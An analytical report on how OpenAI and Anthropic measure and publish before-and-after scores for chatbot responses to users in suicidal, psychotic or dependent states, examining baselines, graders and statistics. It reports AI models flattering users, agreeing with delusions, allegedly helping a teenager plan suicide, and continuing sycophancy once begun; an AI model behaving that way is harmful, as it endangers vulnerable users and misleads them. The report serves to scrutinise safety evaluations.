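# What AI developers' before-and-after figures show about chatbot responses to users in crisis

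## What developers measure when they test crisis responses

People mostly use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for things like homework, email and code, but some write to them while suicidal, while harming themselves, or during an episode of psychosis or mania. The chatbot may respond badly, for instance by agreeing with a delusion or missing a sign that the user is in danger. A crisis failure is a response to such a user that falls short of what the developer or a clinician thinks is right. Developers test for crisis failures before they release a model, and some publish the new model's scores beside those of earlier ones, usually in a system card, the safety report published with the model. The newer model often scores higher. Whether this means that chatbots fail people in crisis less often depends on what the scores measure.

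### Why the figures date from 2025

OpenAI had long scored its models on requests about suicide and self-harm, but when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it had no benchmarks to share for psychosis, mania or emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains before-and-after scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them, because the company had recently withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. On emotional distress, the company wrote only that the problem was hard to measure, partly because such conversations seemed rare, and that it expected to share more soon.

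On 26 August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to a statement from the family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The New York Times and NBC News broke the story, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI responded to the wider concern the same day with a post about its safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that they can weaken in long conversations. The post also gave an early comparison in which GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its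 next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it speak sooner. The suit and the press attention therefore probably led OpenAI to publish its figures earlier than planned.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published fuller figures in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, and a companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It claimed that an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's desired behavior 65% to 80% less often, and promised to test every later release for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. Anthropic published scores for its Claude models after launching Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

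OpenAI now publishes its safety scores while defending itself against a growing set of lawsuits. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026, with a wider range of accusations.

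### From a conversation to a score

A score such as 0.93 condenses several decisions, and the easiest way to see them is to follow one test item through.

OpenAI designs its main offline tests, which it calls Production Benchmarks, to represent challenging conversations from real use. (An offline test is a fixed or simulated set of conversations that a developer runs on a model outside live use.) It builds them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a case might be a conversation in which a user spends an evening telling ChatGPT that strangers are planting thoughts in his head, and the model plays along. Each test item contains the conversation up to one of the user's messages, with the next reply missing.

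The model under test receives that conversation and writes the missing reply on its own. OpenAI explained in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's ChatGPT update, that it runs these tests without the product's additional protections so it can check the model's underlying behavior.

A grader, which for most published scores is itself a language model, then compares the reply with OpenAI's written policy. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI has written detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe good and bad responses. A reply fails if it contains anything the policy disallows and passes otherwise. OpenAI's system cards long called this metric not_unsafe, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the name "safe completion rate". The older name is more accurate, because a clumsy or cold reply could pass if the policy does not forbid it.

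Finally, OpenAI pools the verdicts into a compliance rate, the share of replies that pass. In the August 2026 card, GPT-5.6 Sol has a compliance rate of 0.934 on the fixed self-harm test, so about 66 in every 1,000 graded replies broke the policy. The previous model scored 0.937, and OpenAI treated the two as equal because a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

A pooled score can differ greatly depending on whether the developer counts conversations or replies. The fixed tests grade only the last reply, so each conversation gets one verdict. In its newer tests with simulated users, OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that pass, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). If, hypothetically, a test had 100 conversations with 20 model replies each, and 40 of the conversations contained exactly one bad reply, 40 of the 2,000 replies would be bad and the score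 would be 0.98. Yet 40% of the simulated users would have received a bad reply. Both ways of counting are valid, but a score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98 users in 100 were safe.

### The kinds of test

Developers test models on different inputs and use different judges to assess the replies, and each method detects some failures and misses others.

The simplest test is a single message with no history. Anthropic writes artificial messages about suicide and self-harm and sorts them into clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones (such as a question about prevention research) and ambiguous ones (such as fiction). It can then count both unsafe answers to dangerous requests and refusals of harmless ones. This kind of test catches models that give way at the first request, which current models almost never do. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported safe responses to 98.80%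 of risky single messages, compared with 99.65% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. When every model scores this close to 100%, the test is saturated and can no longer show which model is better. It also cannot detect problems that take time to develop, and OpenAI had admitted weakness in long conversations.

A fixed long conversation, like the item above, addresses that by showing how a model handles a difficult moment forty messages in. Because the user's messages are written in advance, the test cannot show whether the model would have steered the conversation in a better direction.

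Many of these conversations also contain an older model's mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's offline tests as typically very long conversations that include past models' undesired replies. Anthropic runs a similar, separate test using a technique it calls prefilling. It takes real conversations that users have shared through a feedback button, leaves in the replies from older Claude models, and has the new model continue them. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. Anthropic says the test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's errors, not how likely it is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

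In a dynamic test, a second language model plays the user and responds to the tested model's replies over many unscripted turns. OpenAI introduced dynamic tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in March 2026, partly because scores on older tests had little room left to improve. Anthropic tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in a similar way. One Claude model acts out a troubling scenario over dozens of exchanges, another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. Only dynamic tests can show, before release, whether a conversation gradually gets worse partly because of the model's own replies. How well they do this depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a person in crisis, which is hard to establish.

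Some evaluations use clinicians instead of a model to grade responses. For OpenAI's October 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from newer and older models. They can notice a missed warning sign or a wrong tone that a written policy does not cover. But their time is expensive, so the samples are small, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

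Online measurement estimates how often failures occur in live use. Before a launch, developers usually do this with an A/B test, giving some users the new model while others keep the old one, and then comparing samples of the replies. This is the only kind of measurement that involves real users, but the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a short trial turns up few such conversations and even fewer failures, and OpenAI warned that its pre-launch estimates for GPT-5.1 had "wide error bars". The company also has to find the crisis conversations, and its detection system misses some and flags some unrelated ones by mistake.

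These tests also differ in whether they cover the model alone or the product built on it. Anthropic often tests both. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Sonnet 5 responded appropriately 63% of the time on its own and 90% of the time with the system prompt, or standing instructions, used in claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The margins of error, 10 and 6 points respectively, are too small to explain the gap. People who use claude.ai get the model with the system prompt, but people who use another company's app built on the same model may get something closer to the model alone.

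### Relative and absolute change

Developers often report progress as a relative reduction, the fall in failures as a share of the earlier failure rate. If the old model fails at rate *a* and the new one at rate *b*, the relative reduction is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, and the absolute reduction is simply *a* − *b*. The two can give very different impressions. Here is an invented example in which a new model halves its failures both on a hard offline test and in live crisis conversations:

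| | Hard offline test | Live crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's failure rate | 40% | 0.4% |
| New model's failure rate | 20% | 0.2% |
| Absolute reduction | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Failures avoided per 1,000 conversations | 200 | 2 |

A press release could report "failures down 50%" for either column, but the model in the first column still fails one hard case in five, while the model in the second rarely failed to begin with. A sample of 1,000 conversations could not confirm the second improvement, because a drop from four failures to two easily happens by chance. Reported as compliance rates, that change is from 99.6% to 99.8%, which looks negligible even though failures halved.

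The column with the smaller figures can still matter more. With a million live crisis conversations a week, the fall from 0.4% to 0.2% would cut bad responses from 4,000 to 2,000 a week. If the number of such conversations then doubled, the weekly total would return to 4,000, even with the same model and the same 0.2% rate.

Developers do not always publish the rates behind a relative reduction. For sycophancy, OpenAI gave offline scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a relative reduction of about 64%. For live traffic, it gave only the relative reductions, 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The "more than 25%" reduction reported in August 2025 also came without the underlying rates. Anthropic reported that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusion, but its chart showed relative performance, not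 absolute rates. Relative figures like these can show the direction of change but not how many failures remain.

### The question

What would have to be true for a rise in such scores to mean fewer crisis failures? At least four things:

1. The developer has to give both models the same test and grade them in the same way. A stricter policy or a more lenient grader can move a score while the models stand still.

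2. The choice of test cases must not tilt the result. If a developer collects the conversations that its old model handled worst, the old model will look bad on them, and almost any replacement will look like progress.

3. The grader has to be right often enough, which means that a reply it passes is one that a competent clinician would also accept.

4. The gain has to carry over from the test to live conversations, with users who write in ways that no test author thought of.

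People outside the companies can check all four conditions by testing the models on different cases with a different grader and seeing whether the newer models still do better. Any one condition can also fail while the others hold. A developer could meet the first three and still leave its real users no better off, because their conversations go wrong in a way the test didn't cover.

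## OpenAI's claim that newer models fail less often

OpenAI's case rests mainly on the blog post and system card addendum of 27 October 2025. The main figure, 65% to 80% fewer failures, is an estimate from live traffic. OpenAI supported it with scores from model graders and ratings by clinicians.

All three methods found fewer failures by the newer model in all three areas OpenAI examined: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. This agreement is the best reason to believe OpenAI, because the methods have different weaknesses. A model grader may misjudge replies, but clinicians are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The clinicians read only difficult conversations, while the live estimates cover whatever people write. Those estimates depend on a detection system that struggles to find crisis conversations, but the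 offline tests don't need one. The methods are not fully independent, though, since OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the definitions.

### How OpenAI changed the model

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. The company trained it to notice signs of distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI first wrote taxonomies and asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, then trained the model further. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, some writing ideal replies and others rating replies from different models.

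The post includes examples of what OpenAI considers good responses from the newer model. In one, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do that, offers a grounding exercise, and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. In another, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected that this question invites the user to compliment the chatbot. Greenberg pointed out in *OpenAI Discloses Troubling Data on ChatGPT Users' Mental Health* that it could also keep the user chatting longer.

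A large improvement is believable. OpenAI launched GPT-5 without benchmarks for psychosis, mania or emotional reliance, then defined those problems and trained the model on them directly, and a first serious effort on a neglected problem often brings big gains. But OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to measure its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned OpenAI's own rules.

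### Two different baselines

OpenAI did not compare the October model with the same predecessor each time:

| | Model-graded tests | Clinicians' ratings | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% pass | 52% fewer undesired answers | 65% fewer failures |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% pass | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
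| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% pass | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The rise from 77% to 91% is therefore between two versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI released seven weeks apart, not between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI published the size of the reduction in undesirable answers but not the share of GPT-4o's answers that the clinicians had judged undesirable.

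Several press reports blurred this distinction. Greenberg gave the 52% reduction as an improvement on "the previous model", next to the 65% and 91% figures. Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* gave the reductions against GPT-4o and then the model-graded scores, without naming a new baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also left out the baseline for those scores. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4o had passed only about a quarter of the psychosis tests, but OpenAI's October documents contain no such score. Platformer distinguished the two baselines.

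GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Showing whether ChatGPT now responds better to people in crisis than it did in spring 2025 therefore requires a comparison with GPT-4o.

The 15 August version also differed slightly from the model that OpenAI had launched a week earlier. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it felt cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, and the 15 August version is probably the result. OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. But the tests for emotional reliance and psychosis did not exist yet, as OpenAI noted in the addendum, so no standard test would have caught it if the warmer tone made the model more likely to play along with a delusion or encourage attachment. If it did, some of October's improvement may have reversed that damage, though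 there is no direct evidence that this happened.

### What the model graders found

Pass rates make the change in self-harm responses look modest and the other two look enormous. The picture changes somewhat when the same scores are turned into failure rates. The last two rows come from the addendum, which contains separate tests for users who express an intent to harm themselves and for requests for instructions:

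| Test | August failures | October failures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm (post) | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Psychosis and mania (post) | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance (post) | 50% | 3% | 94% |
| Self-harm, intent (addendum) | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions (addendum) | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

The changes in the post's three tests are too large to be due to chance. Each test contained more than 1,000 conversations, so the margin of error on the 14-point gain for self-harm is only about 3 points. OpenAI also went back and ran the new tests on the August model, so both versions answered the same questions and were graded the same way. When OpenAI scored both versions again that November, the October version still did better on mental health and emotional reliance.

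The self-harm figures are harder to interpret because the post and the addendum do not match. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the scores in the two documents are the same apart from rounding. For self-harm, the August model's pass rate is 77% in the post, but in the addendum it is 87.4% on the intent test and 80.5% on the instructions test. Because 77% is lower than both, the post's figure must come from different conversations or a different standard. The post's test may have been stricter. In the post, OpenAI described its scores as compliance with "desired behaviors", whereas a reply passes the addendum's tests if it contains nothing that the policy forbids. However, OpenAI used both descriptions for the same psychosis and emotional reliance scores, so this may not be the reason. Depending on the test, failures on self-harm fell by between 44% and 61%.

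Some of that fall may have little to do with the work on distress. The update was not about sexual content, but failures on the addendum's two tests of it fell by 56% and 58%, more than on either self-harm test. Failures on most of the other unrelated tests fell by less than 30%, and the score for extremism got slightly worse. The October model was somewhat better at following OpenAI's policies in general. That general improvement could explain part of the gain on self-harm, but the gains on psychosis and emotional reliance are much too large for it to explain.

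OpenAI had also worked on self-harm for much longer, which left fewer easy gains. It said in August 2025 that it had been training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. Even so, the October model failed in about one in eleven of the post's difficult self-harm conversations. OpenAI warned that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it had picked the conversations for their difficulty.

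### How much the clinicians' ratings can tell

The clinicians' ratings do not depend on a language model's judgment, and they include GPT-4o. But they cover far fewer responses than the model-graded tests, and OpenAI published no margins of error.

OpenAI gave sample sizes of 630 for suicide and self-harm, 677 for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and 507 for emotional reliance. These add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800" responses clinicians reviewed, so they seem to count responses from all the models together. If the clinicians rated equal numbers from two models, the self-harm comparison uses about 315 responses from GPT-4o and 315 from the new GPT-5.

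How precisely can a sample of that size measure a 52% reduction? The answer depends on how often GPT-4o failed, which OpenAI did not publish. Let *a* be GPT-4o's failure rate, *b* the new model's, and *n* the number of responses per model. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio *b*/*a* between (*b*/*a*) ÷ e^(1.96*s*) and (*b*/*a*) × e^(1.96*s*), where

*s* = √[(1 − *a*)/(*na*) + (1 − *b*)/(*nb*)]

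If GPT-4o failed 40% of the time, a 52% reduction would bring the new model's failure rate to 19.2%, or about 60 bad answers against GPT-4o's 126. Then *s* is about 0.135, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 63%. If GPT-4o failed only 10% of the time, the same reduction would mean about 15 bad answers against 32. Then *s* is about 0.30, and the interval is 13% to 73%.

The same calculation for all three areas gives:

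| Area | Reported reduction | Interval if GPT-4o failed 40% of the time | Interval if GPT-4o failed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 38% to 63% | 13% to 73% |
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 23% to 51% | 3% more failures to 64% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 24% to 56% | 8% more failures to 69% fewer |

The 40% column is probably closer to the truth, because the conversations were difficult and the August GPT-5 failed between 23% and 73% of the time on OpenAI's own hard tests. If so, the clinicians' results are good evidence that the new model did better than GPT-4o on hard cases, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

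The intervals are rough. OpenAI wrote that the clinicians compared the new model with "previous models", in the plural, so they may have divided their ratings among three or more models. With 210 responses per model instead of 315, the interval for self-harm would widen to 34–65% at a 40% failure rate and to 1–77% at a 10% failure rate. However, if both models answered the same prompts, a paired analysis could give narrower intervals. The calculations also don't account for how often the clinicians disagreed about which answers were undesirable.

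The reported reductions also leave many failures. A 39% reduction means that for every 100 undesired answers from GPT-4o on psychosis and mania, the new model gave 61. Platformer read the clinicians' results as a sign that OpenAI "still has a ways to go".

### The estimates from live traffic

The live estimates come closest to measuring how often ChatGPT fails people who are actually in crisis. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025). If failures in these conversations really fell by 65%, the update could have helped many people.

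But OpenAI published less about these estimates than about its tests. The post doesn't give the failure rates before and after the update or the number of conversations behind each estimate. It also gives no margin of error, although the company acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results for events this rare.

Detection errors could make the reported reduction too small or too large. Suppose that OpenAI's system wrongly flags 50 acceptable replies as failures both before and after the update, while real failures fall from 100 to 35. The count would drop from 150 to 85, a reduction of 43%, although real failures had fallen by 65%. If the new model instead fails in subtler ways that the system tends to miss, the reported reduction would be too large.

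OpenAI also defined failure broadly, counting every response that does "not fully comply" with its desired behavior. That presumably includes both a kind reply to a suicidal user that leaves out something the taxonomy calls for and a reply that encourages suicide. The total fell 65%, but the most dangerous responses could have fallen by more or less than that.

OpenAI attributed the 65% reduction for self-harm to both "additional safeguards and the improved model." Around the same time, it had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Before the update, ChatGPT had been passing the sensitive parts of conversations to OpenAI's slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's release notes, the updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations just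 as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so the company began routing them to Instant, which replies faster.

A better reply can come from training or from routing, which makes no difference to a user in crisis but matters when comparing models. The live figure for self-harm describes ChatGPT as a product, so the offline tests are better evidence about the model.

### Long conversations

In August, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said a chatbot might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. In October, it reported that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Wired that the company now saw much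 less of this gradual decline but that there was still room for improvement.

If the result holds, OpenAI has made progress on one of the most worrying weaknesses, how its models behave in long conversations, since many people who say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions describe talking to it for hours at a time. But the accompanying chart covers only requests for self-harm instructions, and a model could refuse all of them and still spend hours agreeing with a user's delusion.

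The figure is also surprisingly high. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, yet the October model did better on them than on the addendum's ordinary test of requests for self-harm instructions, which it passed 89% of the time. OpenAI may have scored the two tests differently. If "reliability" is a share of replies rather than conversations, it will tend to be higher. OpenAI does not specify in the post's text which count it used.

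### From GPT-4o to the October model

OpenAI's October tests use the August GPT-5 as their baseline, so measuring progress since GPT-4o also requires comparing GPT-4o with that first GPT-5. Some of OpenAI's figures from August 2025 make this comparison. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the launch announcement, reported that sycophantic replies had fallen by more than half on prompts designed to elicit them. This is relevant to crises because a model that flatters people may also agree with their delusions. But the prompts tested for flattery in general, and a model that flatters less could still respond badly to someone with mania. The more relevant figure is the cut of over 25% in "non-ideal" responses to mental health emergencies that OpenAI reported later that month.

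The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o directly and found a 39% reduction in failures on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. Combining the August and October figures would give a larger reduction of 74%. If GPT-5 failed 25% less often than GPT-4o in August, and the October version failed 65% less often than the August one, then the October model's failure rate would be 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%, of GPT-4o's.

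The model-graded scores are even harder to reconcile with the clinicians' ratings. The October model failed 8% of the psychosis and mania test, and the clinicians' ratings put its failure rate 39% below GPT-4o's. If the clinicians and the model grader had judged the same conversations by the same standard, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the test. The August GPT-5 failed 73%, so it would have been more than five times as likely to fail as the model it replaced. On emotional reliance, GPT-4o would have failed about 5% of the time, while the August GPT-5 failed 50%. Only the self-harm figures fit together reasonably well, at about 19% for GPT-4o and 23% for the August GPT-5.

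GPT-5 may really have been that much worse than GPT-4o in August, but this would contradict OpenAI's statement that it was better. More likely, the clinicians and the model grader measured different things. The clinicians may have applied a stricter standard or read harder conversations, in which case they would have judged the October model's answers undesirable much more than 8% of the time. The model-graded tests may also have been unusually hard for the August GPT-5, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

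OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the clinicians' failure rates for each model, or by running GPT-4o on the October tests. Other researchers can make their own comparison. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API, which outside developers use to access its models, at that time.

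## Anthropic's claim of improvement across Claude generations

Anthropic's figures have a steadier baseline than OpenAI's because its December 2025 post compared the Claude 4.5 models with one older model, Claude Opus 4.1. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic published the scores as well as the size of the improvement, and the newer models did much better. They also did better on Anthropic's main test of sycophancy but badly on another. The improvement is much harder to find in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which extend the series.

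### Suicide and self-harm in the December 2025 post

Claude models come in several sizes. Of the three sizes in the post, Opus is the largest, Haiku is the smallest, and Sonnet is in between. Anthropic reported how often each model responded appropriately:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
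| Long conversations | 56% | – | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | – | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic ran all three tests without the claude.ai system prompt, to see how the models behave on their own. The scores also leave out a claude.ai safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's reply. A small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner that points users to crisis services.

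The older model, Opus 4.1, already did well on single messages, mishandling about 28 in every 1,000 with clear risk. The 4.5 models mishandled between 7 and 14. A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing to discuss suicide at all, so Anthropic also counted refusals of harmless requests. Opus 4.1 refused none of these and the 4.5 models refused fewer than one in 1,000, so the improvement didn't come just from refusing more.

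The models differ far more in the long conversations. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's not_unsafe metric, which a cold or clumsy reply can pass. Opus 4.1 fell short in 44% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 22% and Opus 4.5 in 14%, a relative reduction of 68% between the two Opus models.

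Anthropic thinks the newer models did better partly because they can acknowledge a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. For example, if a user writes that his family would be happier without him, a good reply takes his pain seriously but does not agree that they would be.

The post doesn't give the number of long conversations, but the gains over Opus 4.1 would exceed the margin of error even with only 50 per model. Opus 4.5 gained 30 points, and the margin would be about 17. Sonnet 4.5 gained 22 points, and the margin would be about 18.

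Anthropic describes the prefilled conversations as a harder test. Opus 4.1 did much worse on them than on the long conversations, and Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse, but Opus 4.5 scored 91% on the prefilled conversations and 86% on the long ones. A model can fail at any point in a long conversation, but may have fewer chances to fail when it only continues an existing one. So the 91% does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 is better at correcting a conversation that has gone wrong than at handling one from the start. The prefilled test may also favor newer models, since Anthropic took the conversations from older Claude models that had handled some of them badly.

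These are still strong results. Three differently designed tests all showed improvement, and Opus 4.5 failed less than a third as often as Opus 4.1 on both kinds of conversation. It still handled about one in seven long conversations badly.

### The automated audit for sycophancy

Anthropic has tested Claude for sycophancy since 2022, before it released a model to the public. It treats sycophancy largely as an alignment problem, meaning a question of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The system card for Opus 4.5 covers sycophancy in the same assessment as the model's capacity for sabotage.

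Anthropic's main tool is the automated behavioral audit, a dynamic test in which one Claude model, the auditor, acts out a worrying scenario with the model being tested, and another model, the judge, grades the transcript. In an invented example, the auditor might play a man who thinks a radio host is sending him coded messages and who offers what he sees as new evidence after every reply. A good model would stay kind to him but keep declining to confirm that the messages are real, while a sycophantic one might first call his theory interesting and eventually help him decode the broadcasts.

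The 70% to 85% reductions in sycophancy and encouragement of delusions come from the audit, and Anthropic published no absolute rates for either behavior. Encouragement of delusions could have fallen from 20% of audits with Opus 4.1 to between 3% and 6% with the newer models, or from 2% to between 0.3% and 0.6%. Anthropic wrote that it had previously considered Opus 4.1 to have very low rates of sycophancy, which suggests that the absolute gain was small. But a scenario written to provoke delusional talk is much harder than an ordinary conversation, so Opus 4.1 could have had a low rate in everyday use and a high one in the audit.

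Anthropic has also released an open-source version of the audit, called Petri, which anyone can run on any company's models. In November 2025, Anthropic found that its 4.5 models were less sycophantic on Petri than every other leading model it tested. Outsiders can easily check this claim by rerunning the comparison, but if they use the same scenarios and instructions, they also adopt Anthropic's idea of what sycophancy looks like. Tests that outsiders design themselves are a stronger check.

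### A test on which the 4.5 models did badly

Anthropic also used prefilling to test sycophancy. It gave the 4.5 models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and checked whether they would change course. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic acknowledged that, at face value, all its models had a lot of room for improvement.

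The same models did very well on the audit, but the audit measures a different ability. In the audit, the model writes all of its own replies, so a low score means that it rarely starts flattering the user. In the prefilled test, the conversation may already contain flattery, and the model has to stop. Opus 4.5 seems to be good at avoiding flattery but bad at stopping once it has begun, so if it slips into flattery early in a real conversation, it may well continue.

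Some of the failures may not be real, though. Anthropic tested the models on a broad set of older conversations, not just those with inappropriate replies, so some probably contained little to correct. If Anthropic counted a model as failing whenever it continued in the same way, the true rates of correction would be higher than 10% to 37%.

Anthropic explains the scores as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that users could experience this as excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The order of the scores fits this explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because the models also differ in size and in other parts of their training. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in warmth.

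Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4.1 on this test either. The 10% could be better or worse than Opus 4.1's score, so it shows a weakness in the 4.5 models but not whether that weakness is growing.

Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the prefilled conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, but in only 10% of those on sycophancy. One plausible reason is that the danger is explicit when a user talks about suicide, and Anthropic has trained its models to respond to it. Mania can be much less obvious. A user who has not slept for three days and wants to put his savings into a new company may sound like any other excited founder, and a model that is slow to stop flattering him could keep encouraging the plan.

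### The scores in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic added a more capable class of model above Opus. It releases these models in two forms, Mythos and Fable, which share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has stronger safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for vetted organizations.

This table shows how often each model responded appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Rows in italics mark where Anthropic changed its evaluations. In the December, July and September figures, the first column of scores is for the model without a system prompt.

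| Published | Model | Long conversations | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 56% | – |
| December 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | – |
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 86% | – |
| *Updated graders* | | | |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 64% | – |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 94% | – |
| *"Routine evaluation updates"* | | | |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
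| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| *Small updates to some scores* | | | |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

From top to bottom, the first column of scores rises to 86%, falls to 64%, rises to 94% and then drops to between 54% and 69%, all within nine months. Changes to the tests probably account for part of this variation, so the safest comparisons are between models in the same block.

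The April scores come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic put the new model 30 points ahead of Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card, calls this the largest gain in any of ten risk categories. It attributes the gain to updated graders, which check for referral to crisis services and for concerns about the role of AI that Anthropic raised in an earlier card. A new grader can't make a model better, so the summary may mean that the new criteria exposed failings in Opus 4.6 that Mythos Preview did not share. The updated criteria could also explain why Opus 4.6 scored 22 points below Opus 4.5's December result.

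The drop from 94% for Mythos Preview to 54% for Mythos 5 is harder to explain. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, it reported "some regressions" in how they handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, so the model probably did get worse. But "some regressions" is a mild description of a 40-point fall, which suggests that the test also became harder. However, Opus 4.6 scored 64% in April and Opus 4.8 scored 61% in July, which is what one would expect if the two Opus models were equally good and the test had hardly changed. Scoring Mythos Preview on the July test would help separate the two explanations.

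Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains how the company builds these conversations. Its policy experts write a description of a simulated user, including personality, goals and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages from that description. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

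The models in the July and September blocks show no clear improvement. Opus 5 scored 8 points above Opus 4.8, with a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference. Even the largest gap, 15 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, is slightly smaller than its margin of about 17. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model, scored 4 points apart. Anthropic did not claim a clear improvement among these models, and described Opus 5's results on suicide and self-harm as comparable to Opus 4.8's.

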